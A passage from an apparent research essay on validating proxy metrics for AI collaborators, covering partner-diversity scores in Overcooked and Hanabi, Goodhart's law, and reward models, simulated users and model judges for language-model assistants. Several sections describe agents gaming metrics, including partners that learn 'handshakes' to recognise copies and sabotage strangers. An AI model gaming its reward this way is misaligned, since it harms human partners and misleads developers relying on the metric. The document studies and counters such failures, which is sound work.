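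If the developer then relies on the metric and stops testing high-scoring agents with people, they will have no way to tell when gains in the metric stop carrying over to people. Schultzberg proposes continuing to test a random share of the changes that the metric would have approved.

### Many kitchens and no partner population

For Overcooked, training in many kitchens is like a drug that works in a new way. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents purely in self-play, but in many different kitchens. Their generator starts with the walls of one of five standard kitchens and places the pots, onions, dishes and serving hatches at random, while making sure that the cooks can still finish a soup. It can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. They kept the five standard kitchens out of training, so their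 agents had to cope with unfamiliar kitchens and unfamiliar partners at once.

A simpler game shows why new surroundings might prepare an agent for new partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a small grid and score when they stand on different goal squares. If the goals never move, self-play agents settle on a private convention, such as "I go up and you go down". When the starting points and goals change every round, no such convention works. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 in cross-play on the original version of the game, which they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for a perfect player.

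In the main experiment, 80 people played Overcooked, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. They scored significantly more with agents trained in generated kitchens than with Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in the kitchen used in the game. They also found the agents trained in generated kitchens the most adaptable and least frustrating, and bumped into them least often.

A population of one has zero divergence. Replacing Fictitious Co-Play with this method would therefore lower the diversity score to its minimum while improving results with people, which is the reverse of the surrogate paradox.

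E3T, which also has no partner population, scored highest with people. It trains an agent with a copy of itself that makes some random moves. But people gave higher ratings to the agents trained in generated kitchens. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to people will follow them even when their plan is poor, which lowers the score. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the criterion is scores with people or people's ratings, and a metric that predicts gains in score may not predict gains in ratings.

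Jha and colleagues also tried adding E3T's random moves to training in generated kitchens. The average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28, so the effect of making partners less predictable can depend on the rest of the training. Varied partners and varied kitchens may still be compatible, since Jha and colleagues think the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

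### The winning population had the lowest divergence

Zhang and colleagues combined varied partners with generated kitchens. Their 73 participants did best with the agent from the least diverse population. The table covers all five standard kitchens this time, and compares their partner population with those of three rivals that scored lower with people. CoMeDi trains partners to be incompatible with one another.

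| Method | Divergence, average of five kitchens | Divergence of the most similar pair in any kitchen | Training kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.299 | 0.089 | Generated |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.309 | 0.067 | One |
| Maximum-entropy population | 0.336 | 0.005 | One |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 | One |

The winning method had the lowest average divergence of the four, which counts against using diversity to choose between methods. This is weak evidence of a general trend, though, because the winner would have the lowest divergence one time in four by chance.

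In the two kitchens where people played, the winning population was the least diverse of the four even when diversity is measured by the most similar pair of partners. Defenders of diversity could point out that, by this measure, the winning population is the most diverse overall, and that two of the maximum-entropy partners are almost identical in one kitchen.

A better defence is that the comparison changed several things at once. Besides seeing more kitchens, the winning agent was also trained to predict the next state of the game. Doing this well requires anticipating the partner's next move, and cross-play scores dropped clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed the task. In medical terms, the treatment probably had effects on the outcome that bypassed the marker.

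The score also may not have measured the diversity that mattered. It covers eight partners per method, but the winning agent trained with early, middle and late snapshots of six partners, and such snapshots were essential to Fictitious Co-Play.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method of Jha and colleagues, which uses generated kitchens but no partner population, and people scored less with it. In a simpler game, where two players had to meet at one of two goals, that method earned about half as much when both the partner and the goal positions were new. Both methods varied the surroundings, so varying the partners as well seems to have helped, although the prediction task may account for some of the gain.

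### Evidence for diversity when little else changes

Strouse and colleagues came closest to a clean test with people. They trained agents with the same learning algorithm, network design and kitchens, and changed only the training partners. People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a version trained without the early snapshots. But removing those snapshots both cut the number of distinct partners from 96 to 32 and left only experts, so the benefit could come from training with more partners, or weaker ones, rather than from diversity in general.

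With the human proxy, Strouse and colleagues tested two sources of variety separately and together. The table shows soups delivered per round.

| | Expert partners only | Early snapshots included |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with one network design | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| Partners with varied network designs | 7.0 | 9.9 |

Varied designs added 2.3 deliveries when all the partners were experts but none when the population already included snapshots. Extra diversity may therefore help only when the population is poor. If so, a single slope cannot describe how gains in diversity carry over to people, and the developer should estimate the slope for populations like the ones now in use.

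*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for a different kind of diversity. A language model writes descriptions of distinct ways to play, such as focusing on carrying onions to the pot, and turns each one into a program. The diversity score is the average distance between the descriptions, so two cooks who do the same job by different routes may not count as different. Larger populations were more diverse by this score, and agents that trained with them did better with their hardest unfamiliar partner. Those partners were all scripted programs, so the link between this score and performance with people remains untested.

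Other changes to training can add to the gains from a diversity bonus. *Beyond Partner Diversity* describes a method that keeps such a bonus and also rewards actions that set up a teammate's next move. The method then trains the final agent to steer the team towards patterns of play that have worked well. In a kitchen where the cooks must pass ingredients along a chain, ten people averaged 251 points with this agent and 217 with one from a maximum-entropy population. The gains in the other two kitchens that paired one person with one agent were not statistically significant. A developer who credited the whole improvement to diversity would expect too much from the next increase in the diversity score.

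### An experiment that changes only diversity

The developer can test whether diversity helps, all else being equal, by selecting populations instead of changing how partners train. The developer trains a few hundred partners with one method in generated kitchens, then picks 24 pairs of eight-member populations from this pool. The two populations in a pair match in skill and in how randomly their members act, but one has a higher divergence. The difference in divergence ranges from 0.02 to 0.12 bits across the pairs.

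One new agent then trains with each population. In 12 of the pairs, the agents train in a single kitchen, and in the other 12 they train in thousands of generated ones. The learning algorithm, network, number of steps and any prediction task are the same throughout. Within a pair, both agents start from the same random numbers and see the same kitchens in the same order. McKee and colleagues similarly gave populations of different sizes identical sets of training levels, so that they would not mistake the effect of a level for the effect of population size.

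People play with both agents from a pair, without knowing which is which, and choose one. With 100 choices per pair, and the same real variation between comparisons as in the invented example, each half of the experiment has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average advantage of 4.5 percentage points for the more diverse population. The advantage would have to differ by more than 6 points between the halves for the experiment to detect the difference. If each person judges two pairs, the experiment needs 1,200 people, far more than took part in any of the Overcooked studies described so far.

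The gap in divergence varies across the 24 pairs, so they also provide a trial-level test. The developer can plot each pair's gap in divergence against the difference in popularity between its two agents, correct for sampling noise, and calculate a prediction interval for the next population.

If the more diverse populations win only in the single-kitchen half, training in varied kitchens probably already gives agents the experience that varied partners would add, and a developer who trains in many kitchens can ignore the score. If they win in both halves, a developer has good reason to choose the more diverse of two otherwise similar populations. If they win in neither, the earlier correlation across 24 agents probably came from something that accompanied diversity, and the developer should look for that instead.

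## Testing what happens when the metric is optimised

If the more diverse populations win in both halves of the experiment, the developer will want to raise the diversity score further, either by adding a diversity bonus to the training reward or by training many agents and keeping the highest scorer. Both methods optimise the metric. The experiment compared populations with ordinary scores, so it cannot show whether people will also like agents with extreme scores.

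### Choosing the best of 100 agents

Selecting among finished agents is the milder form of pressure, and a developer can calculate its effect in advance. If the metric is normally distributed, the best of 100 agents will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the metric and the human criterion are jointly normal with correlation r,

expected gain in the criterion = r × gain in the metric

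With a correlation of 0.3, the selected candidate is expected to score about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean on the criterion, but it still has about a 22 per cent chance of being a worse partner than the average candidate.

| Candidates | Gain in the metric | Expected gain in the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 |

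Training 10,000 agents instead of 100 adds about 0.4 standard deviations to the criterion. Keeping 100 agents but using a better metric, with a correlation of 0.46, would add the same amount.

This calculation treats the metric as the agent's true quality plus a normally distributed error. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The determinant of event counts is prone to such errors because a cook who picks up and puts down the same onion 30 times as often as usual can multiply the score by 900.

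The next table shows an agent's expected quality given its score. In both columns, the errors have the same variance and the correlation is 0.3. The heavy-tailed errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Metric, in standard deviations above average | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
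| 5 | 1.50 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.12 |

When a metric's errors are heavy-tailed, most of them are still small, so a fairly high score usually reflects quality, but an extreme score almost always comes from a large error, and the agent that earned it is barely better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows more generally that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the metric and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

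*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar result for training that penalises an agent for drifting from its starting policy, as in the Hanabi proxies' training. If the metric's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no gain in quality. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, training can keep improving quality.

A developer should therefore plot the scores before selecting anything. If one population scores far above the rest, someone should watch its members play. Converting the scores to ranks doesn't help, because the same population still comes first.

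### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall shown in the table of candidates. Choosing the candidate with the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score, so the winner's quality is predictably lower than its score suggests. This happens with every inexact metric, but the developer can estimate the shortfall and allow for it.

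Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its relationship with quality is different. Suppose that a diversity of d bits raises people's ratings by 40d − 40d² points. A developer who has seen only populations between 0.1 and 0.3 bits finds gains of 3.6 to 8.4 points and draws a straight line through them. At 0.9 bits, the line predicts a gain of 22.8 points, but the actual gain is 3.6. The relationship can also change abruptly. In the populations that Zhao and colleagues trained with the largest entropy bonuses, actions were almost uniformly random on average, and more entropy at that point can only mean more noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and notes that a sharp change is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

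Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer changes the metric without changing what made it informative. This happens in the surrogate paradox when training time affects both diversity and skill. A bonus that makes partners walk in pointless loops raises their diversity score but adds no skill. Manheim and Garrabrant add a less obvious case, in which the developer changes the shared cause itself. If every population now trains for the maximum time, diversity and ratings may both improve, but because training time no longer varies, the remaining differences in diversity may no longer predict ratings. The developer would then have to stop using the score, even though the change succeeded.

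In adversarial Goodhart, someone else's actions break the relationship between a metric and what it is meant to measure. The standard example is from colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The number of dead cobras had been a fair measure of progress until people had a reason to breed cobras. The same thing can happen when an AI partner in training is rewarded for a metric and has a way of raising it that no agent had used before, even if the partner doesn't intend anything.

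### Partners that learned to sabotage strangers

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) describe such a case in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. They wanted a partner population that covers the different conventions people might follow, and they used low cross-play as the sign of a new convention.

They trained the policies one after another. Each had to score highly with a copy of itself and badly with whichever earlier policy suited it best. They justify this with a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the population's coverage:

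improvement ≥ p × (self-play score − highest cross-play score with an earlier policy)

Here p is the probability that a future partner will play like the new policy. Training increases the difference in brackets but leaves out p, so it also rewards policies unlike any person's play.

Optimising the metric produced policies that use handshakes. A handshake is an otherwise pointless move that reveals whether the partner is a copy. For example, a cook starts the game by putting a plate in a strange place. A copy picks it up, and the two cook normally. Any other partner carries on fetching onions, and the first cook then ruins the game, for instance by doing nothing. The handshake barely lowers the self-play score, while the sabotage makes the cross-play score very low even if the two policies would otherwise cook in the same way.

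A low cross-play score was reasonable evidence that agents used different strategies as long as training gave them no reason to sabotage each other. Once training rewarded low scores, a low score could also come from sabotage, which was often easier to learn than a different strategy.

### How mixed-play removes the incentive

Sarkar and colleagues added a third kind of practice game, called mixed-play. The program picks a random moment in the game. Until then, it chooses each player's moves at random from the new policy or the earlier one, and training ignores the points. From that moment on, the new policy controls both players and earns points as usual. A failed handshake now proves nothing, because the partner may be about to become a copy, and a cook who has already started to sabotage loses points. The full method, CoMeDi, maximises

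self-play score − α × cross-play score + β × mixed-play score

where α and β set the weights of the last two terms.

They tested different mixed-play weights in Balance Beam, a game in which two players stand on a line with five positions. On each turn, both players must move one or two positions at the same time. They gain a point for landing on the same position and otherwise lose a fifth of a point for each position between them. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. A game has two moves, so a perfect score is 2.

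The first policy, trained in ordinary self-play, behaved much like a handwritten partner that breaks ties by going right. A useful second policy would therefore suit a partner that goes left. The table shows the second policy's results.

| Mixed-play weight | Self-play | Cross-play with the first policy | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score | Score with left-going partner |
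|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the second policy had the lowest cross-play score, so the metric rated it the most diverse. But it stepped off the line in 16 per cent of its games with the first policy, and it did the worst of the four with the left-going partner. Subtracting cross-play from self-play would not have revealed the problem, because that difference is also largest at a weight of 0 (2.01, compared with 1.80 at a weight of 0.5).

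A weight of 0.25 stopped the players stepping off the line, but the policy still made poor moves to keep cross-play low. With a weight of 0.5, it played perfectly with itself and did best with the left-going partner. A weight of 1 was too high. In 24 per cent of cross-play games, the second policy did exactly what the first one did, so it added less variety.

Sarkar and colleagues suggest tuning the cross-play weight first and then choosing a mixed-play weight at which the mixed-play score is slightly less than half the self-play score. They also point out that the method can fail when players can exchange signals without lowering their score, because they can then repeat the handshake after the switch, and sabotage is rewarded again.

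### Mixed-play with 25 people

Sarkar and colleagues next tested whether mixed-play improves the agent that people play with. They trained two populations of eight Overcooked policies, one with mixed-play and one without, and then trained one agent per population to imitate its policies while playing well with itself. They compared these two agents with a self-play agent and an agent from a population trained with a bonus for choosing different actions. The 25 participants played two 40-second rounds with each agent in random order, first in the Cramped Room kitchen and then in Coordination Ring. The table shows the average number of dishes served.

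| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi, with mixed-play | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Low cross-play only | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| Different actions | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

In Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent outperformed each of the other agents (p < 0.001) and got the best ratings on every survey question. It also outperformed an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 with a separate group of eight people.

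The comparison with the low-cross-play agent is the most informative because the two agents differ only in the mixed-play weight. But mixed-play also made the partners more skilful. In Coordination Ring, partners trained with mixed-play scored 4.92 to 5.99 dishes in self-play, while those trained without it scored 2.75 to 4.56. In Cramped Room, the ranges overlapped and the gap between the two agents was smaller. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the partners' greater skill rather than the absence of sabotage. The study also tested only one final agent per method in each kitchen, so a lucky training run could account for part of the difference.

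In Cramped Room, the agent trained for low cross-play without mixed-play still did better with people than the self-play agent. Optimising a metric too far can produce an agent that is better than the old method's but worse than it could have been, and comparing it only with the old method would not reveal the shortfall.

Sarkar and colleagues also estimated which of the eight conventions each person followed most. In Coordination Ring, 20 people mostly followed the first, which came from ordinary self-play, three followed the eighth and two the third. In Cramped Room, nobody mostly followed the first, and 24 of the 25 people were split between two others. The additional conventions were useful in Cramped Room, but several of the eight were not the main convention for anyone in either kitchen.

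### A different remedy in Hanabi

Sabotage is easy to count in Hanabi because a player can deliberately lose a life by playing a card that the hints have already shown to be unplayable. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* trained new agents to be incompatible with each of four existing ones. Its simple baseline played a quarter of its training games with the existing agent and received inverted rewards in those games. The proposed method, ADVERSITY, also inverts rewards but prevents the agent from working out when they are inverted.

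| Existing agent | Cross-play, baseline | Cross-play, ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game, baseline | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers rank hints | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Prefers colour hints | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Copies human play | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief learning | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

The baseline again looks better by the metric, with cross-play scores of practically zero, but it got them by deliberately losing lives. It also sabotaged 1.57 times per game when paired with existing agents it had not trained against, so it had learned to treat any unfamiliar partner this way. ADVERSITY agents had higher cross-play scores but made so few of these moves that ordinary mistakes and risky bets could explain them.

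ADVERSITY relies on the cards being hidden, which means that a player's record of hints and moves usually fits many possible hands. Which hands are likely depends on the conventions of the partner who gave the hints. At each turn, the program randomly treats the partner as either the existing agent or a copy of the agent being trained. If it picks the existing agent, it draws a hand that fits the record, assuming that this agent made all the earlier moves, and inverts the reward for the next moves. The same record can therefore lead to either kind of reward, so the agent cannot learn to sabotage only unfamiliar partners.

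ADVERSITY relies on redrawing hidden cards, so it wouldn't work in Overcooked, where both cooks see everything. It also takes a lot of compute, which makes it hard to produce a large population. Mixed-play doesn't need hidden information, but Sarkar and colleagues do not expect it to match ADVERSITY in Hanabi.

The Hanabi results suggest another way to spot sabotage. The baseline agents scored close to zero with almost every partner, whereas the ADVERSITY agents did better with some than with others. An agent that follows an unusual but sincere convention should score well with at least a few partners who play similarly.

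### When hiding the partner's identity is not enough

Both remedies assume that agents need to recognise a stranger before they can sabotage one. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* gives a counterexample in which each player moves once and sees nothing beforehand. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both get the points shown.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
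| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

One policy plays A and C, and another plays B and E. Each scores 1 with itself, and the two score 0 together. If the first policy switches from C to D, it scores only 0.9 with itself, and the combination of B and D scores −1. The difference between average self-play and average cross-play rises from 1 to 1.45, even though D is worse than C whatever the other player does. The switch doesn't depend on the partner's identity, so hiding that identity cannot prevent it.

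The proposed solution requires every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out D, which is never a best response. In practice, each policy trains only to score well with a specially trained helper. The helpers steer the policies towards diversity and are discarded after training. In Cramped Room, CoMeDi policies scored 220 points with themselves but 2 with each other, because they blocked the dish dispenser by standing in front of it. Policies trained under the constraint scored 240 in both cases.

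A remedy for sabotage can also become less effective as the population grows. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* tested this in a game where two moving points have to meet at one of four places and can end the game by leaving the area. Training only for low cross-play scores led to sabotage in 59 per cent of cross-play games. CoMeDi averaged 9 per cent, and its first six policies never sabotaged, so a, check of those six alone would have missed the problem. The seventh sabotaged 17.5 per cent of games and the eighth 57 per cent, perhaps because the earlier policies had used up most of the ways to differ without sabotage. The paper's own method, in which policies practise self-play from many of the situations that arise in cross-play, averaged 1.1 per cent.

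### Finding the strength at which the curves part

These failures appeared only once training optimised the metric strongly enough, so the developer has to test it at several strengths of optimisation. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated partners. Its method repeatedly creates training partners that the current agent handles badly, and a competence weight controls how capable these partners must remain. Raising the weight made the training partners more cooperative and increased scores during training, but scores with unfamiliar partners were highest at intermediate weights. Choosing the weight by training scores alone would therefore have led to worse performance with unfamiliar partners.

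The test with people starts with a range of bonus weights, including zero and at least one that the developer expects to be too strong. At each weight, the developer trains eight populations from different random starting points and trains one agent with each population, keeping the kitchens, population size and number of steps the same. People then choose between an agent trained with the bonus and one trained without it, without knowing which is which. The results might look like this invented example, with 400 choices per weight.

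| Bonus weight | Divergence, in bits | Share choosing the agent trained with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 50% (by definition) |
| 1 | 0.26 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.55 | 52% |
| 16 | 0.70 | 38% |

Divergence and people's preference for the agent rise together up to a bonus weight of 2. Divergence then keeps rising, while preference levels off and falls. A developer who tested only the first three weights would find a nearly perfect correlation between the two and predict that about 77 per cent of people would choose the agent at a weight of 8, but the actual figure is 52 per cent.

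Each share has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so 61 per cent is not reliably better than 60. The developer should stop at a weight of 2, the last one at which people's preference clearly rose with the metric. The written plan should include the stopping rule, because it is easy to interpret several noisy percentages wishfully. Choosing the highest percentage also favours lucky results, just as choosing the highest metric does, so a new group of people should compare the chosen agents with the old ones before release.

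By watching games at each weight, the developer can spot a problem before it shows up in the ratings. The developer can check whether moves that a sincere partner has almost no reason to make, such as blocking the dish dispenser for ten seconds, become more common. Counting such moves can still miss some sabotage. The Hanabi baseline sabotaged less often by the official count when its partner preferred colour hints, because colour alone rarely proves that a card is unplayable. It played cards blindly instead, which was nearly as harmful but was not included in the count.

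The safe weight applies only to the method the developer tested. A longer training run, a larger population or a better learning algorithm can push the metric further at the same weight, as the eighth CoMeDi policy did after six harmless ones. After every such change, the developer should repeat the test at the current weight, a lower one and a higher one. If people's preference no longer increases as the weight rises to its current value, the developer should test the full range again.

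### Constraints, combined metrics and new human data

A constraint prevents a failure that the developer already knows about. Wang, Nativi and colleagues prove how much protection a competence weight gives. If a training partner maximises the agent's shortfall plus λ times the score it could achieve with its own best partner, that achievable score is at least

λ / (λ + 1) × highest possible score + 1 / (λ + 1) × lowest possible score

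If scores can range from 0 to 100, a weight of 1 guarantees 50 points and a weight of 4 guarantees 80. The guarantee assumes that training finds the true maximum. It also covers only games played from the start with the partner's preferred teammate, so a cook could still stop working as soon as a stranger takes an unexpected route. ROTATE therefore also applies the competence requirement to situations that arise with strangers. In a small game with an explicit sabotage move, partners trained without this requirement were almost certain to sabotage in over a third of the possible situations, while partners trained with the full method almost never did.

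Constraints can also exclude useful partners. A beginner who forgets the dishes may not be playing a best response to anyone. Leaving such partners out could recreate the weakness that Fictitious Co-Play fixed by including early snapshots.

Combining metrics helps most with selection. Suppose two metrics each correlate at 0.3 with the human criterion and have unrelated errors. Their average correlates at 0.41, and choosing the best of 100 agents by that average raises the criterion by about 1.0 standard deviation, compared with 0.75 with either metric alone. If the two metrics correlate with each other at 0.6, the average raises it by only about 0.84, so a second version of the same diversity score adds little.

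Training on a combined metric is riskier because the training can raise the total through whichever part is easiest to increase. Setting a minimum for each part limits this, but only if the parts cover what matters. In Balance Beam, self-play and cross-play scores together still favoured the saboteur because neither measured good faith. A second metric may be more useful if the developer keeps it out of training. It is time to ask people for their judgments if the diversity score keeps rising but scores with partners produced by another method stop improving.

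New human data are the only remedy that can catch a failure nobody anticipated, since people will notice a bad partner even if no metric describes what is wrong with it. The data have to come from agents trained at the new strength. More ratings of the old agents make the estimate of the old correlation more precise but do not show whether it still holds for the new agents.

The metric can reduce the number of agents that people need to test. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, and the developer uses the metric to shortlist ten of the 100 agents, then gets accurate human ratings of those ten. The winner will be about 2.0 standard deviations better than average, compared with 0.75 if the developer chooses by the metric alone and 1.5 if people rate ten agents picked at random.

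## Applying the tests to language-model collaborators

A language-model assistant that helps someone draft a letter or fix a program is also an AI partner, but its work has no built-in score. Developers of these assistants therefore use metrics that imitate human judgment. The table lists three common kinds.

| Training metric | Construct it claims to measure | Human criterion that can check it |
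|---|---|---|
| Reward model: a neural network fitted to people's choices between responses | How much people prefer a response | Choices between responses that the network has not seen |
| Simulated user: a language model that plays the person in a conversation and sometimes rates it | How well the assistant helps someone over several turns | What real people do, and how they rate the assistant, on the same tasks |
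| Model judge: a language model that scores work against a rubric, a written list of criteria | Quality as the rubric describes it | People's scores under the same rubric |

A metric designed to imitate human judgment can be invalid, even though its design can make it look valid. It imitates the answers that specific people gave to one question at one time, and training will reward the model for exploiting any errors in the imitation.

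### Reward models and inconsistent preferences

A reward model works like the Bradley-Terry model from the target game, except that a neural network computes the values. It reads a request x and a response y and returns a number r. For each pair in which a person preferred response y₁ to y₂, training reduces

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If the first response's number is 1 higher than the second's, the model predicts that people will choose the first response 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses with high values of r. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

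The usual check is accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model scores the person's chosen response higher. People's inconsistency limits this share. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated their choices after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. People who pick the response they really prefer 80 per cent of the time would repeat their choices about 68 per cent of the time, so even a reward model that always identified the real preference would predict only about 80 per cent of their choices.

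Choices that people had first marked "much better" matched 73.9 per cent of the time, and those marked "slightly better" 58.6 per cent. The study therefore tested its models only on the strong preferences. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the close calls, which are mostly what a developer faces when choosing between two good assistants.

High accuracy does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard accuracy test, produced worse results when used for training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, on which models score about 20 points lower on average, and reported that its scores correlate highly with how well the models perform in use.

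*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a weaker link for reward models that have to predict individual tastes. Its benchmark scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with results when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.37 when it was used to train the assistant. Two rival benchmarks reached at most 0.14. These coefficients are all consistent with a sample of six reward models, and in a sample that small, a correlation of 0.37 or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A developer therefore can't tell from these results whether the benchmark predicts anything.

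### Simulated users in training

Scoring one response at a time can penalise a useful question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. In one response, the model provides code straight away, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. In another, the model first asks which splitting tool the user has in mind. A model judge that rates immediate helpfulness scores the first response higher, although its code is wrong.

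CollabLLM, their training method, scores a response by what happens next. A language model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns, and each continuation receives

score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets the penalty for it, and a model judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reward for the response is the average score over several continuations.

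In simulated document editing, this training raised interactivity from 0.46 to 0.92. Because the reward included a model's rating of interactivity, that gain mainly shows that training reached its own target. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. People who used the CollabLLM assistant reported 17.6 per cent higher satisfaction than those who used the untrained one, and finished 10.4 per cent sooner. The method evidently helped, but a comparison of three assistants cannot show that a higher reward generally means a more satisfied user.

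### Simulated users compared with real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how closely simulated users resemble people. They used τ-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a simulated customer. They had 451 people play the customer across the test's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators.

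The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Simulated customers made the job easier by being polite and supplying all the details at once. For example, 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of those from GPT-4o. On an index that combines behaviour, success rates and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Zhou and colleagues tried to improve one simulator by giving it instructions based on these findings, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

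GPT-5.1 also gave the finished conversations higher ratings than people did, especially on how human the agent seemed. If the gap were the same for every agent, it would not change their ranking. The study collected human ratings of only one agent, so it can't show whether the gap is the same for the others.

A simulator's accuracy also depends on who the real users are. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), as summarised in Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate differed by up to 9 percentage points between simulators. Simulators underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. A developer who checks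 a simulator only against an average user could miss this difference.

Other results are more encouraging. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared AI interviewers in simulated and human studies and found that the two sets of results correlated at 0.74 to 1 on 10 of 12 measures. It also warns that people's subjective experiences are hard to predict without asking them.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, compared a user simulator's ratings with people's. The simulator privately rates each of the assistant's responses before writing the user's next message. Across 909 real conversations about maths and document writing, its average rating of each conversation had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the person's rating, depending on the simulator's size. Models only instructed to act as users reached 0.24 to 0.34. Noise in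 the human ratings probably lowers these correlations, since each conversation has only one human rating.

### Rubric scores from a model judge

How closely model judges agree with people varies widely and seems to depend on what they are asked to judge. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 rated how much a chatbot flattered users and agreed with them. On 160 conversations, its ratings correlated with human ratings at least as well as two human raters' scores correlated with each other. Flattery is visible in the text, but judging whether help was useful requires knowing what the user needed.

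*ProactBench* (2026) covers that harder question by testing whether assistants offer useful help that nobody asked for. A GPT-5.4 judge graded answers as fail, partial or pass. It matched the consensus of at least three people on 29 of 45 answers (64.4 per cent) and was within one grade on 42.

*ProcessPrefBench* (2026) tests whether assistants respect a person's preferences about how to work when the task changes. It reports Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

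kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The version of kappa used here gives partial credit for near misses. It was 0.52 and 0.53 between the judge and each of two human raters, and 0.72 between the raters. But the raters had reached only 0.27 before they discussed how to apply the rubric, so the written criteria alone did not determine the score. The judge was also stricter about whether an answer had completed the task, failing 12 of 30 answers while the raters failed 4 and 3. The sample deliberately included many answers that the judge had flagged, so these failure rates don't apply to answers in general.

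Developers can also fit the rubric itself to people's choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write a new rubric for each research question. The preferred report scored higher under these rubrics in 65.7 per cent of unseen pairs, while two experts agreed on 71.4 per cent. The paper treats the experts' agreement as a practical upper limit, though a metric that predicts what most experts prefer can exceed it by agreeing with the majority more often than two individual experts agree with each other.

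All these figures concern single answers or pairs of answers. A developer comparing assistants averages over many answers, which cancels the judge's errors if they affect every assistant equally. In ProactBench, exact agreement ranged from 57 to 73 per cent across five assistants, but each assistant had only 7 to 11 answers, so that spread could easily be due to chance.

### Building a metric from about 80 labels

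When no existing metric fits a task, a developer can build one from a small set of human ratings. *AutoMetrics*, by Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), does this by first having a language model propose criteria and rubrics for the task. The program then adds suitable metrics from a bank of 48 and uses regression to find the combination that best predicts the human ratings. Finally, it writes a report with the weight of each part, so that a person can remove criteria that make no sense.

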